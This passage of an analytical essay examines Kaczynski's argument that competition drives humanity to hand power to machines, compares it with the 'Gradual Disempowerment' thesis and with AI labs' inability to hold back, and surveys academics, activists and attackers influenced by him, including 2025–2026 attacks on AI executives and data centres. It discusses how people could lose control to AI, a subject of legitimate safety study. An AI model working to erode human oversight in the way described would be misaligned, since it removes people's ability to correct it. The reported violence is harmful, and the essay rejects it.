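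The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who argued that people cannot agree even with hindsight on whether cars were a good thing, so they can hardly decide in advance which inventions to forgo. Joy's argument does not require such a broad judgment, because governments did not have to weigh up the whole of biology before they banned anthrax bombs. The philosopher Max More made a stronger objection in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that no one could persuade every company, government and hidden group to stop, and that forcing them to would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

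In his reply, *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) again quoted Kaczynski before revealing who he was. The passage, which he first attributed to "one observer", argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled but thought the benefits far greater. Few people, he wrote, would want to return to the short, poor and disease-filled lives of two centuries ago. He believed that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave it to terrorists, and he preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He cited computer viruses as a hopeful precedent, putting their damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit people get from computers.

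This answers Joy better than it answers Kaczynski. People defend themselves against viruses because viruses do harm, whereas paragraph 173 is about machines that people are glad to have. Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He meant this as a reason to continue, but it comes close to Kaczynski's complaint that people will no longer be free to stop.

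### Why competition might defeat foresight

Kaczynski later gave a better reason why people might see the danger and still not stop, in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) and again in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). He uses the term "self-propagating system" for anything that tends to promote its own survival and spread, whether or not its members intend this. Examples include wolf packs, companies, states and political movements. The systems best suited to surviving and spreading tend to be the ones that do so. Kaczynski concedes that this is a tautology, but thinks it draws attention to things people overlook.

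Kaczynski's main example is a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more food, support more people and raise a larger army. Its neighbours conquer any kingdom that spares its trees for the future. Soon only reckless kingdoms are left, and they all collapse when the forest is gone. Their rulers may have foreseen the collapse, but any ruler who tried to prevent it by sparing trees would have been conquered first.

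Kaczynski thinks the same thing is now happening to the whole world. Fast transport and communication allow organizations to operate everywhere, and competition concentrates power in a few of them. When small kingdoms ruined their land, the damage was mostly local, but today's organizations are so powerful and closely connected that he considers a global disaster nearly certain. He suggests that such disasters are why astronomers have found no signals from other civilizations. In a note he cites Joy's essay on the further danger of self-copying organisms, so by then each man had used the other's work.

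Kaczynski doubts that the rivals could agree to hold back, since the leading powers have failed to abolish war or nuclear weapons or to limit carbon emissions. He also does not think that a single world power would be stable if one rival won, because it would still be so complex and tightly connected that small faults could spread. Its factions would turn on one another once they had no outside enemies to unite against. New groups would also keep arising and escaping notice or suppression until some were strong enough to challenge the world power.

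Kaczynski considers the reasonable objection that the cells of an animal's body are also self-propagating systems, yet cooperate without any outside threat. He replies that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to achieve this and discarded countless failures along the way. He argues that at most a few hundred organizations could compete for world dominance, and that the world could not survive many of their failures.

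Kaczynski admits that he cannot prove his propositions and calls them "intuitively plausible". The most important is that natural selection favours those who pursue short-term advantage with little or no regard for the long term. This holds only where restraint is a disadvantage that rivals can quickly exploit. Japan fits this argument poorly. After the Tokugawa shoguns subdued the country's warring lords in the early seventeenth century, builders stripped much of its forest. The authorities then restricted logging, villagers planted trees, and the regime lasted more than 250 years. Jared Diamond describes this in *Collapse*, which Kaczynski cites for a Mayan parallel to his kingdoms. A power without serious rivals exercised foresight and did not soon break apart, though Kaczynski could answer that Japan was isolated and had no modern technology.

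He also goes too far when he writes that nobody has limited the development of powerful but dangerous technologies. By 2011 most countries had banned biological and chemical weapons, and the United States and Russia had retired most of their Cold War nuclear warheads.

### People whom nobody needs

Some technology enthusiasts accept much of this description. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, wrote in The Technium that Kaczynski was right to see technology as a system that seizes resources for its own expansion. Kaczynski nevertheless mocks Kelly in *The techies' wet-dreams*, part of *Anti-Tech Revolution*, along with Kurzweil and others who expect technology to bring them something like utopia and, in many cases, immortality.

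Kaczynski notes that governments and companies now look after many people who are of no use to them, such as the very old and prisoners serving life sentences. He thinks they do so because they still need most people, who feel compassion and would resent a society that threw them away when they grew old. Once machines can do everyone's work more cheaply, he argues, nobody's resentment will matter, and selection will favour systems that eliminate people, perhaps in stages to reduce the risk of rebellion. The machines would only have to be better than people at the technical decisions on which an organization's survival depends, which they could be without understanding music or being able to hold a conversation.

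Kurzweil expects people to keep up by merging with the machines. Kaczynski replies that any human part will last only while it is useful enough to keep, and that competition will eliminate love, compassion and the desire for freedom. He thinks the same would happen to a mind copied into a computer. He calls the belief in technological immortality "Technianity" and compares it to a religion, with the Singularity, the moment when progress is supposed to become explosive, as its Judgment Day and the techies as its chosen few. The comparison explains why people might hold the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false.

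Kaczynski points to cuts in pensions and benefits in the United States and Europe as an early sign of what is coming. Most rich countries spend a larger share of their income on social programmes than they did in 1980, but this does not refute him, because those countries still need their people.

Kaczynski misjudged the demand for advanced AI. In a note, he seriously doubts that the leading powers and companies will ever need machines with general intelligence beyond the human level, and so whether they will pay to develop them. The note remains in a revised text that includes notes from as late as January 2018. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all made such machines an explicit goal, and the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, largely for AI. The mistake does not undermine Kaczynski's argument, which he says does not require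 such machines. His own theory should have led him to expect the spending, because a company that holds back risks losing to competitors that do not.

### Gradual disempowerment

The closest argument in current AI research comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They contend that people could permanently lose influence over society without any sudden takeover by AI. They make six core claims, most of which have a counterpart in Kaczynski:

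| Kulveit and colleagues | Kaczynski |
|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this. | Disagrees: the system already makes people fit its needs. |
| People influence these systems by voting and spending, and because the systems need their work and thought. | Agrees that organizations look after people they need, but expects little from consumer pressure. |
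| As AI replaces people, this influence weakens. | Agrees. |
| AI will follow existing harmful incentives more effectively. | Similar: competition rewards those who ignore long-term harm. |
| Trouble spreads between systems, as when companies use their wealth to shape laws. | Similar: corporations use advertising and nationalism to weaken resistance. |
| People could end up unable to influence events or even to feed themselves. | Goes further: expects a disaster that only the simplest organisms might survive. |

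The mechanism is much the same too. Kulveit and colleagues write that no AI needs to scheme or grab power. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from other states. They draw on economists such as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, and on AI researchers such as Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, but don't cite Kaczynski, Joy or Kurzweil. They seem to have reached the argument independently, although they may have read work they don't cite.

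They also offer evidence that Kaczynski lacks. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to give them less say. This supports the claim that political influence rests partly on being needed, but it fits less well with Kaczynski's prediction that systems will eliminate useless people. Kuwait and Qatar could pump their oil without most of their citizens' labour, but their rulers pay those citizens generously.

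Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and governments to require human oversight of critical decisions and tax the revenue AI generates. They do not propose to bring industry down. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping people's loss of influence.

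Delegation of the kind both arguments describe is already happening quickly. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, so it also delegated part of the measuring. But people supervised the work, and the figure gives no reason to think they could not have taken it back. Control would be in doubt if the supervisors could no longer recognize a bad decision, or if the company could no longer do the research without the model.

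### Whether AI companies can hold back

The leaders of AI companies may be in a similar position to the rulers of Kaczynski's forest kingdoms, who could see disaster coming and still not stop. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from an American nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies went on to build more powerful models.

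The companies could agree on limits, but Kaczynski would say that enforcing an agreement is far harder than talking about one. Past experience with voluntary restraint supports him. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company announced one in response. But the letter gave companies no way to check on each other. The forest kingdoms might have saved their trees if each could have counted its neighbours' trees and joined with others to punish any kingdom that cheated. AI companies would need similar checks, because if some could secretly evade a limit, a company that kept to it would be as exposed as a kingdom that spared its forest. If several rivals stopped at an agreed limit when they could have profited by going on, that would be strong evidence against Kaczynski's view.

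### The comparison with the Unabomber

Critics have used the resemblance between Kaczynski's argument and current fears about AI to discredit them. When he died in 2023, the newsletter Pessimists Archive wrote that his scenarios would sound very familiar to anyone following the AI debate, and blamed calls for over-regulation on "the very AI doomerism Kaczynski amplifies". Sagar (2026) writes more bluntly in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism* that something "has gone seriously wrong" with a worldview "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber".

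Pessimists Archive also gives reasons besides the association with Kaczynski. It points out that more people had jobs in 2023 than ever before, although he predicted a growing surplus of workers. This counts against paragraph 175, though the world's population had also grown. It does not test paragraph 173, which is about machines that can do everything better than people. The newsletter also warns that heavy regulation could leave powerful AI in the hands of a few. That worry about an elite is reasonable, but sharing AI more widely would not prevent the drift into dependence on machines, because millions of people could each delegate their decisions to their own machines.

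The charge of standing too close to Kaczynski is weaker. As Joy wrote, calling him a Luddite does not dismiss his argument. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would eventually keep people much as people keep domestic animals, and an author's conduct does not affect how plausible that idea is. Closeness is also a poor test because optimists about technology share some of Kaczynski's views. Kurzweil agrees with him that the good and bad parts of technology are entangled, and Kelly agrees that technology expands by a logic of its own.

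In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil's imaginary reader, Molly, says that terrorism makes people think the terrorist's ideas are crazy. Kurzweil answers that it also leads some people to suspect the ideas have some merit. Both reactions are mistakes, because a bombing is not evidence for or against a claim about machines.

It makes more sense to ask which premises separate the drift argument from Kaczynski's revolution. A person who accepted paragraph 173 would still have to believe all of the following:

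- The drift is almost certain. Kaczynski himself writes only that people "might easily" let it happen.
- Nothing milder can stop it, whether that means keeping people trained to take over, giving up particular technologies or making enforceable agreements.
- Its results would be worse than the collapse of industry, in which billions of people could die.
- A revolution would succeed, and industry would not simply grow back.

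Joy accepted part of the reasoning and proposed treaties, inspections and an oath for scientists. To justify violence, someone would also have to believe that killing particular people would help and that the killer was entitled to make that decision for them. Moen notes in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski's case for violence also assumes that the futures he fears are worth avoiding whatever the sacrifice.

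## Groups, readers and attackers who took up these ideas

Hardly anyone who took up Kaczynski's ideas accepted all of them. Some readers agreed with his argument against technology but rejected the killing, and several of the attackers who invoked him had little interest in that argument.

### Skrbina and other academics

David Skrbina, a philosopher who taught at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, began writing to Kaczynski in prison in 2003. Kaczynski's replies make up a good part of *Technological Slavery*, and Skrbina wrote its introduction. Skrbina asked readers to judge Kaczynski's case against technology separately from his crimes.

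Skrbina also makes his own argument in *The Metaphysics of Technology* (2015), where he claims that technology is a force at work throughout nature and that human inventions are only its latest product. Ellul, by contrast, regarded technique as something people made. Skrbina's view would explain why people fail to control technology, but it also makes it hard to see how they could reverse it. He still hopes that they will withdraw from advanced technology gradually and by plan. The rivalry between countries that Kaczynski described would be a serious obstacle to such a plan.

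Other academics have taken the manifesto seriously without accepting it. *The Unabomber's Ethics* cites a 1998 *New York Times* article in which the political scientist James Q. Wilson called the manifesto carefully reasoned and argued that anyone who considered it the work of a madman would have to say much the same of Rousseau and Marx. Wilson was addressing Kaczynski's sanity, not whether the manifesto was correct.

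Moen worried that by discussing ideas spread through violence, scholars might help make violence an effective way of spreading them. He discussed Kaczynski's views anyway, partly because they were already widely known. That is a good reason to publish a criticism of them, but a weaker reason to help Kaczynski publish a book, which gave him new readers.

### Deep Green Resistance and Kaczynski's lawful followers

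Derrick Jensen, an American environmental writer, argued in *Endgame* (2006) that no civilization can be sustainable and that people should bring this one down. In 2011 he published *Deep Green Resistance* with Lierre Keith and Aric McBay, and an organization of the same name formed around the book. Its members want to end industrial civilization because they think it will otherwise kill most of the living world. Kaczynski claimed that an early collapse might save human lives. Jensen's similar claim about forests, rivers and fish is easier to defend, since a halt to industry would spare many of them.

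The book *Deep Green Resistance* calls for one kind of group that works publicly and within the law, and another that secretly sabotages the infrastructure industry depends on. The organization of the same name says it belongs only to the first kind and wants no contact with the second. This separation protects its members from prosecution, but it also means they recommend sabotage without controlling who carries it out or who gets hurt, which could include hospital patients who depend on electricity.

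Green anarchists shared many of these aims but disliked the organization, which had leaders and a code of conduct. A second dispute was about transgender people. McBay left in 2012 after Jensen and Keith overruled a policy of including them, and the *Earth First! Journal* cut ties with the group the following year. Jensen and Keith are radical feminists who see men's power over women and the destruction of nature as parts of the same problem. Kaczynski would have counted them among the leftists he wanted to keep out of his movement.

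A few small groups follow Kaczynski more closely. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes one called Anti-Tech Revolution, which aims to dismantle the technological system by legal and non-violent means. It shares its name with Kaczynski's 2016 book. Followers of this sort keep his single goal but do not use bombs as he did. In the book, Kaczynski mainly tells them to recruit, prepare and wait for a crisis, so it is hard for anyone, including them, to tell whether they are making progress.

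### The eco-extremists

Individualidades Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (roughly, Individuals Tending towards the Wild) began attacking scientists and universities in Mexico in 2011. Its early statements borrowed heavily from Kaczynski's manifesto. That August it injured two professors, Armando Herrera Corral and Alejandro Aceves López, at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. Aceves worked on robots. In November somebody killed Ernesto Méndez Salinas, a biotechnologist, in Cuernavaca, and the group claimed the murder more than a year later. In June 2016 it claimed the killing of José Jaime Barrera Moreno, who worked in the chemistry faculty at the National Autonomous University of Mexico. By then people in other countries were using its name. In January 2017 an attack claimed by its Chilean branch injured Óscar Landerretche, the chairman of the state copper company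 Codelco, at his home in Santiago.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, has done much of the recent research on violence against technology. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) counts forty-eight attacks that the network claimed before its activity declined. It may have carried out fewer. In May 2017 it claimed the killing of Lesvy Berlín Rivera Osorio, a young woman found dead on the National Autonomous University's campus, but a court later convicted her boyfriend. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* reports that the network also falsely claimed murders in the United States. A group can look more powerful by claiming other people's crimes, so its claims alone are poor evidence that it carried out an attack.

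The group kept Kaczynski's hatred of technology and devotion to wild nature, but within a few years it gave up on revolution. *Stop the Machines* (Lubrano, 2025) explains that eco-extremists expect industrial civilization to destroy itself and are not fighting for a better future. They see their violence as nature's revenge on the "hypercivilised", people who have become cogs in the system. They therefore defend indiscriminate attacks, including on shopping malls and public events.

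The eco-extremists depart sharply from Kaczynski, who murdered people for a goal he thought would set others free. They have no goal that an attack could advance or set back, so they do not need to ask whether a death helped. If everyone who lives in a city is guilty, they also have no reason to spare anyone in particular. Zerzan's anarchism does not support them either, because it opposes domination, and a killer who appoints himself nature's avenger dominates his victims completely.

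### Far-right attackers

Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway on 22 July 2011, eight in Oslo and 69 at a Labour youth camp on Utøya. He posted a 1,500-page manifesto before the attacks. At his trial he said that 60 per cent of it came from other documents, and Johnson (2026), in *Radicalizing Men*, notes that Kaczynski's manifesto was one of them. Breivik took passages on the psychology of leftists and changed some to attack "cultural Marxists", his name for the people he blamed for immigration.

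The man who murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022 also used Kaczynski's criticism of leftists. He took his environmental passages from the gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, according to *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), published by the ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague.

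Neither Breivik nor the Buffalo attacker adopted Kaczynski's main argument against technology. Breivik attacked a government and the young members of a political party, and the Buffalo attacker chose his victims by race. Both could have written much the same things if Kaczynski had never published anything about technology. His paragraphs on the left were useful to both men because the passages are abusive, sound like psychology and do not depend on the rest of the essay.

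Eco-fascists, who combine white supremacism with the defence of nature, are among Kaczynski's admirers, but he called himself their adversary and dismissed Nazism as a "kook ideology". According to ICCT, he also favoured blending races and cultures, though as a revolutionary strategy. Some eco-fascists share his wish to bring the system down, but they want the collapse to clear the way for a white state, which was never his aim. One such group, the small Green Brigade, attacked a Swedish mink farm in 2020.

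### What Luigi Mangione read

On 4 December 2024, a gunman in New York killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione, a 26-year-old with two degrees in computer science.

Mangione had read Kaczynski's manifesto and reviewed it on Goodreads in January 2024. He wrote that Kaczynski was "rightfully imprisoned" but was better seen as an "extreme political revolutionary" than as a crazy Luddite. Sagar reports that Mangione later complained in his private journal that Kaczynski's indiscriminate killing would put off "normies", and that he thought targeted assassinations were needed instead.

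This is good evidence that Mangione thought about Kaczynski when he considered how violence looks to the public, but not that he wanted to end industrial society. The notes that investigators attribute to him complain about health insurance companies, and people who want fairer access to medicine are asking for more of what the technological system provides. Sagar considers Kaczynski the most prominent of Mangione's scattered influences but doubts that anyone will ever know how much direct influence he had. Mangione also read other books, and millions of people have read the manifesto without hurting anybody.

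### "Uncle Ted"

Most people who encounter Kaczynski's ideas today probably do so through jokes. Social media users call him "Uncle Ted" and put lines from his manifesto under photographs of his cabin or an irritating new gadget. Someone who shares such a picture may only dislike smartphones.

Other images are sincere. ICCT found that neo-Nazi Telegram channels treated Kaczynski as one of a "holy trinity", with Breivik and Timothy McVeigh. McVeigh's attack on a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people. Some posts praised Kaczynski's bombs, and others called for attacks on the electricity grid. Joking and sincere posts can look almost the same, so it is hard to estimate how many real followers he has.

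Kaczynski's death in June 2023 brought a new round of articles and posts, and a Netflix film about him followed in 2026. Sagar notes that the manifesto remains a bestseller on Amazon, with thousands of favourable reviews. In November 2026, the month Sagar's article appeared, one of Kaczynski's letters spread widely online after Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than 160 years. In the letter, Kaczynski predicted that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

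Kaczynski's prediction about the future of mathematics looks much more plausible now than it would have a few years ago. But people share the letters in which he seems to have been right and leave out his mistakes, such as his doubts about the demand for advanced AI. Even if he was right about mathematics, that wouldn't show whether people would be better off without technologies such as refrigerators.

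### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

A series of attacks on AI companies and the infrastructure they use has revived interest in Kaczynski. Lubrano attributes many of those in Europe to insurrectionary anarchists, who work in small cells and would rather attack the state and its allies than build organizations. In spring 2025 they damaged Tesla dealerships in cities including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin because they saw the company as a symbol of surveillance. That November a cell attacked the building site of an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris, and accused its owner, Equinix, of complicity in surveillance and in the war in Gaza.

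In January 2026 an attack on Berlin's electricity supply left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power in midwinter. A network called Vulkangruppe claimed responsibility and said it was acting against fossil fuels and power-hungry data centres. In April other cells attacked a research centre under construction in Pisa and electrical facilities near Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. They said they opposed the connection between research and war.

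Somebody attacked the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis on 6 April 2026, reportedly because of a planned data centre. Four days later a man attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then went to the company's headquarters. Security staff there heard him threaten to kill anyone inside, according to the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) in *Criminal Complaint*. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, and the Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2026) reported that California prosecutors had added two counts of attempted murder.

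Moreno-Gama was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" by AI and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". The affidavit does not mention Kaczynski. There may be an indirect connection through Mangione, who had read Kaczynski and was accused of killing an executive, because Moreno-Gama had reportedly spoken months earlier of "Luigi'ing" technology executives. But it is uncertain how much Kaczynski influenced Mangione, and Moreno-Gama could have admired the killing without knowing what Mangione had read.

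Only one of these recent cases has a documented link to Kaczynski. On 3 April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome whom they suspected of preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano describes the suspect as an anarcho-primitivist who ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers. If the allegations are true, he combined Kaczynski's example with the primitivists' aims despite the quarrel between Kaczynski and Zerzan. He had not attacked anyone, and most of his followers may have followed the account only for its pictures of forests.

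### How great the danger is

Lubrano defines anti-technology extremists as people who see technology as one giant machine that includes people, want to save nature and humanity from it, expect an apocalypse, and try to hasten the collapse by acting alone or in small cells. In *Stop the Machines*, he called them a fringe unlikely to threaten society's existence. A year later, in *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he described the attack on Altman's home as another step in a quiet rise in violence over recent years.

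Lubrano may be right that anti-technology attacks are rising, but nobody has measured the increase. He points out that no global database of such attacks exists and that researchers have classified many of them as something else. Journalists also began to look for anti-technology violence after the attack on Altman's home, so some of the apparent increase may come from closer attention. Europol's figures do not settle the matter because they cover all left-wing and anarchist attacks, including many that have nothing to do with technology. These made up 46 per cent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 per cent in 2024 and 36 per cent in 2025. Most damaged property, and they seldom hurt anyone.

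Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026) quotes a survey study published the same year, which found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. A robust association is one that persists when researchers analyse the data in different ways, and it can still be small. The association also does not show that the fear causes the support. People who distrust the government, for example, might be more inclined to both. Very few people who tell a pollster that violence can be justified ever commit any.

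*Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey taken before the 2026 midterm elections in which willingness to commit physical harm had declined across the political spectrum. The decline is evidence against the idea that growing fear of AI is making Americans as a whole more violent, but it does not rule out an effect on a small minority, any one of whom could carry out an attack.

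In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) gives a reason to expect more attacks on individuals. When an AI system harms people, it is often hard to say who was responsible, and he argues that this "accountability gap" turns their anger towards executives and buildings they can see. The idea is plausible but largely untested. It does not fit Moreno-Gama especially well, because he seems to have been angry about a future catastrophe rather than something an algorithm had done to him.

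On this evidence, small groups will probably keep sabotaging power lines and construction sites, and people who work on AI have some reason to fear lone attackers. The evidence does not show a growing movement that follows Kaczynski.

### Who counts as an anti-tech extremist

The label "anti-tech extremism" can easily stretch to cover people who merely oppose particular technologies. Lubrano defines an extremist as someone who wants to eradicate modern technology as a whole, while Abrams includes people who want to destroy a single type, such as AI. Abrams's broader definition covers Moreno-Gama, but it also makes his case look like part of Kaczynski's campaign against industry, even though the views the FBI describes concern only AI.

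HSToday stretches the label further by naming the Zizians as an example. Investigators have linked members of this small American group to several killings, but many members were programmers intensely interested in AI, and the group had no known wish to abolish industry. Officials who treat such groups as alike will misjudge what each is likely to attack.

Lawful critics have the most to lose from a loose definition of anti-technology extremism. The Lowy Institute treats the campaign groups Pause AI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine concern. Pause AI wants governments to agree to halt training of the most powerful models, which would require strong states, international inspectors and considerable computing expertise, all of which Kaczynski wanted to destroy. Neighbours who oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use have even less in common with him. Lubrano warns that governments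 that treat such people as security threats will confirm what extremists say about surveillance and control, and may drive some critics towards them.

Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* recommends that the authorities look for signs of violent intent. Moreno-Gama's reported talk of "Luigi'ing" executives was such a sign, but the belief that AI might cause human extinction was not, since Altman himself had signed the 2023 statement on that risk.
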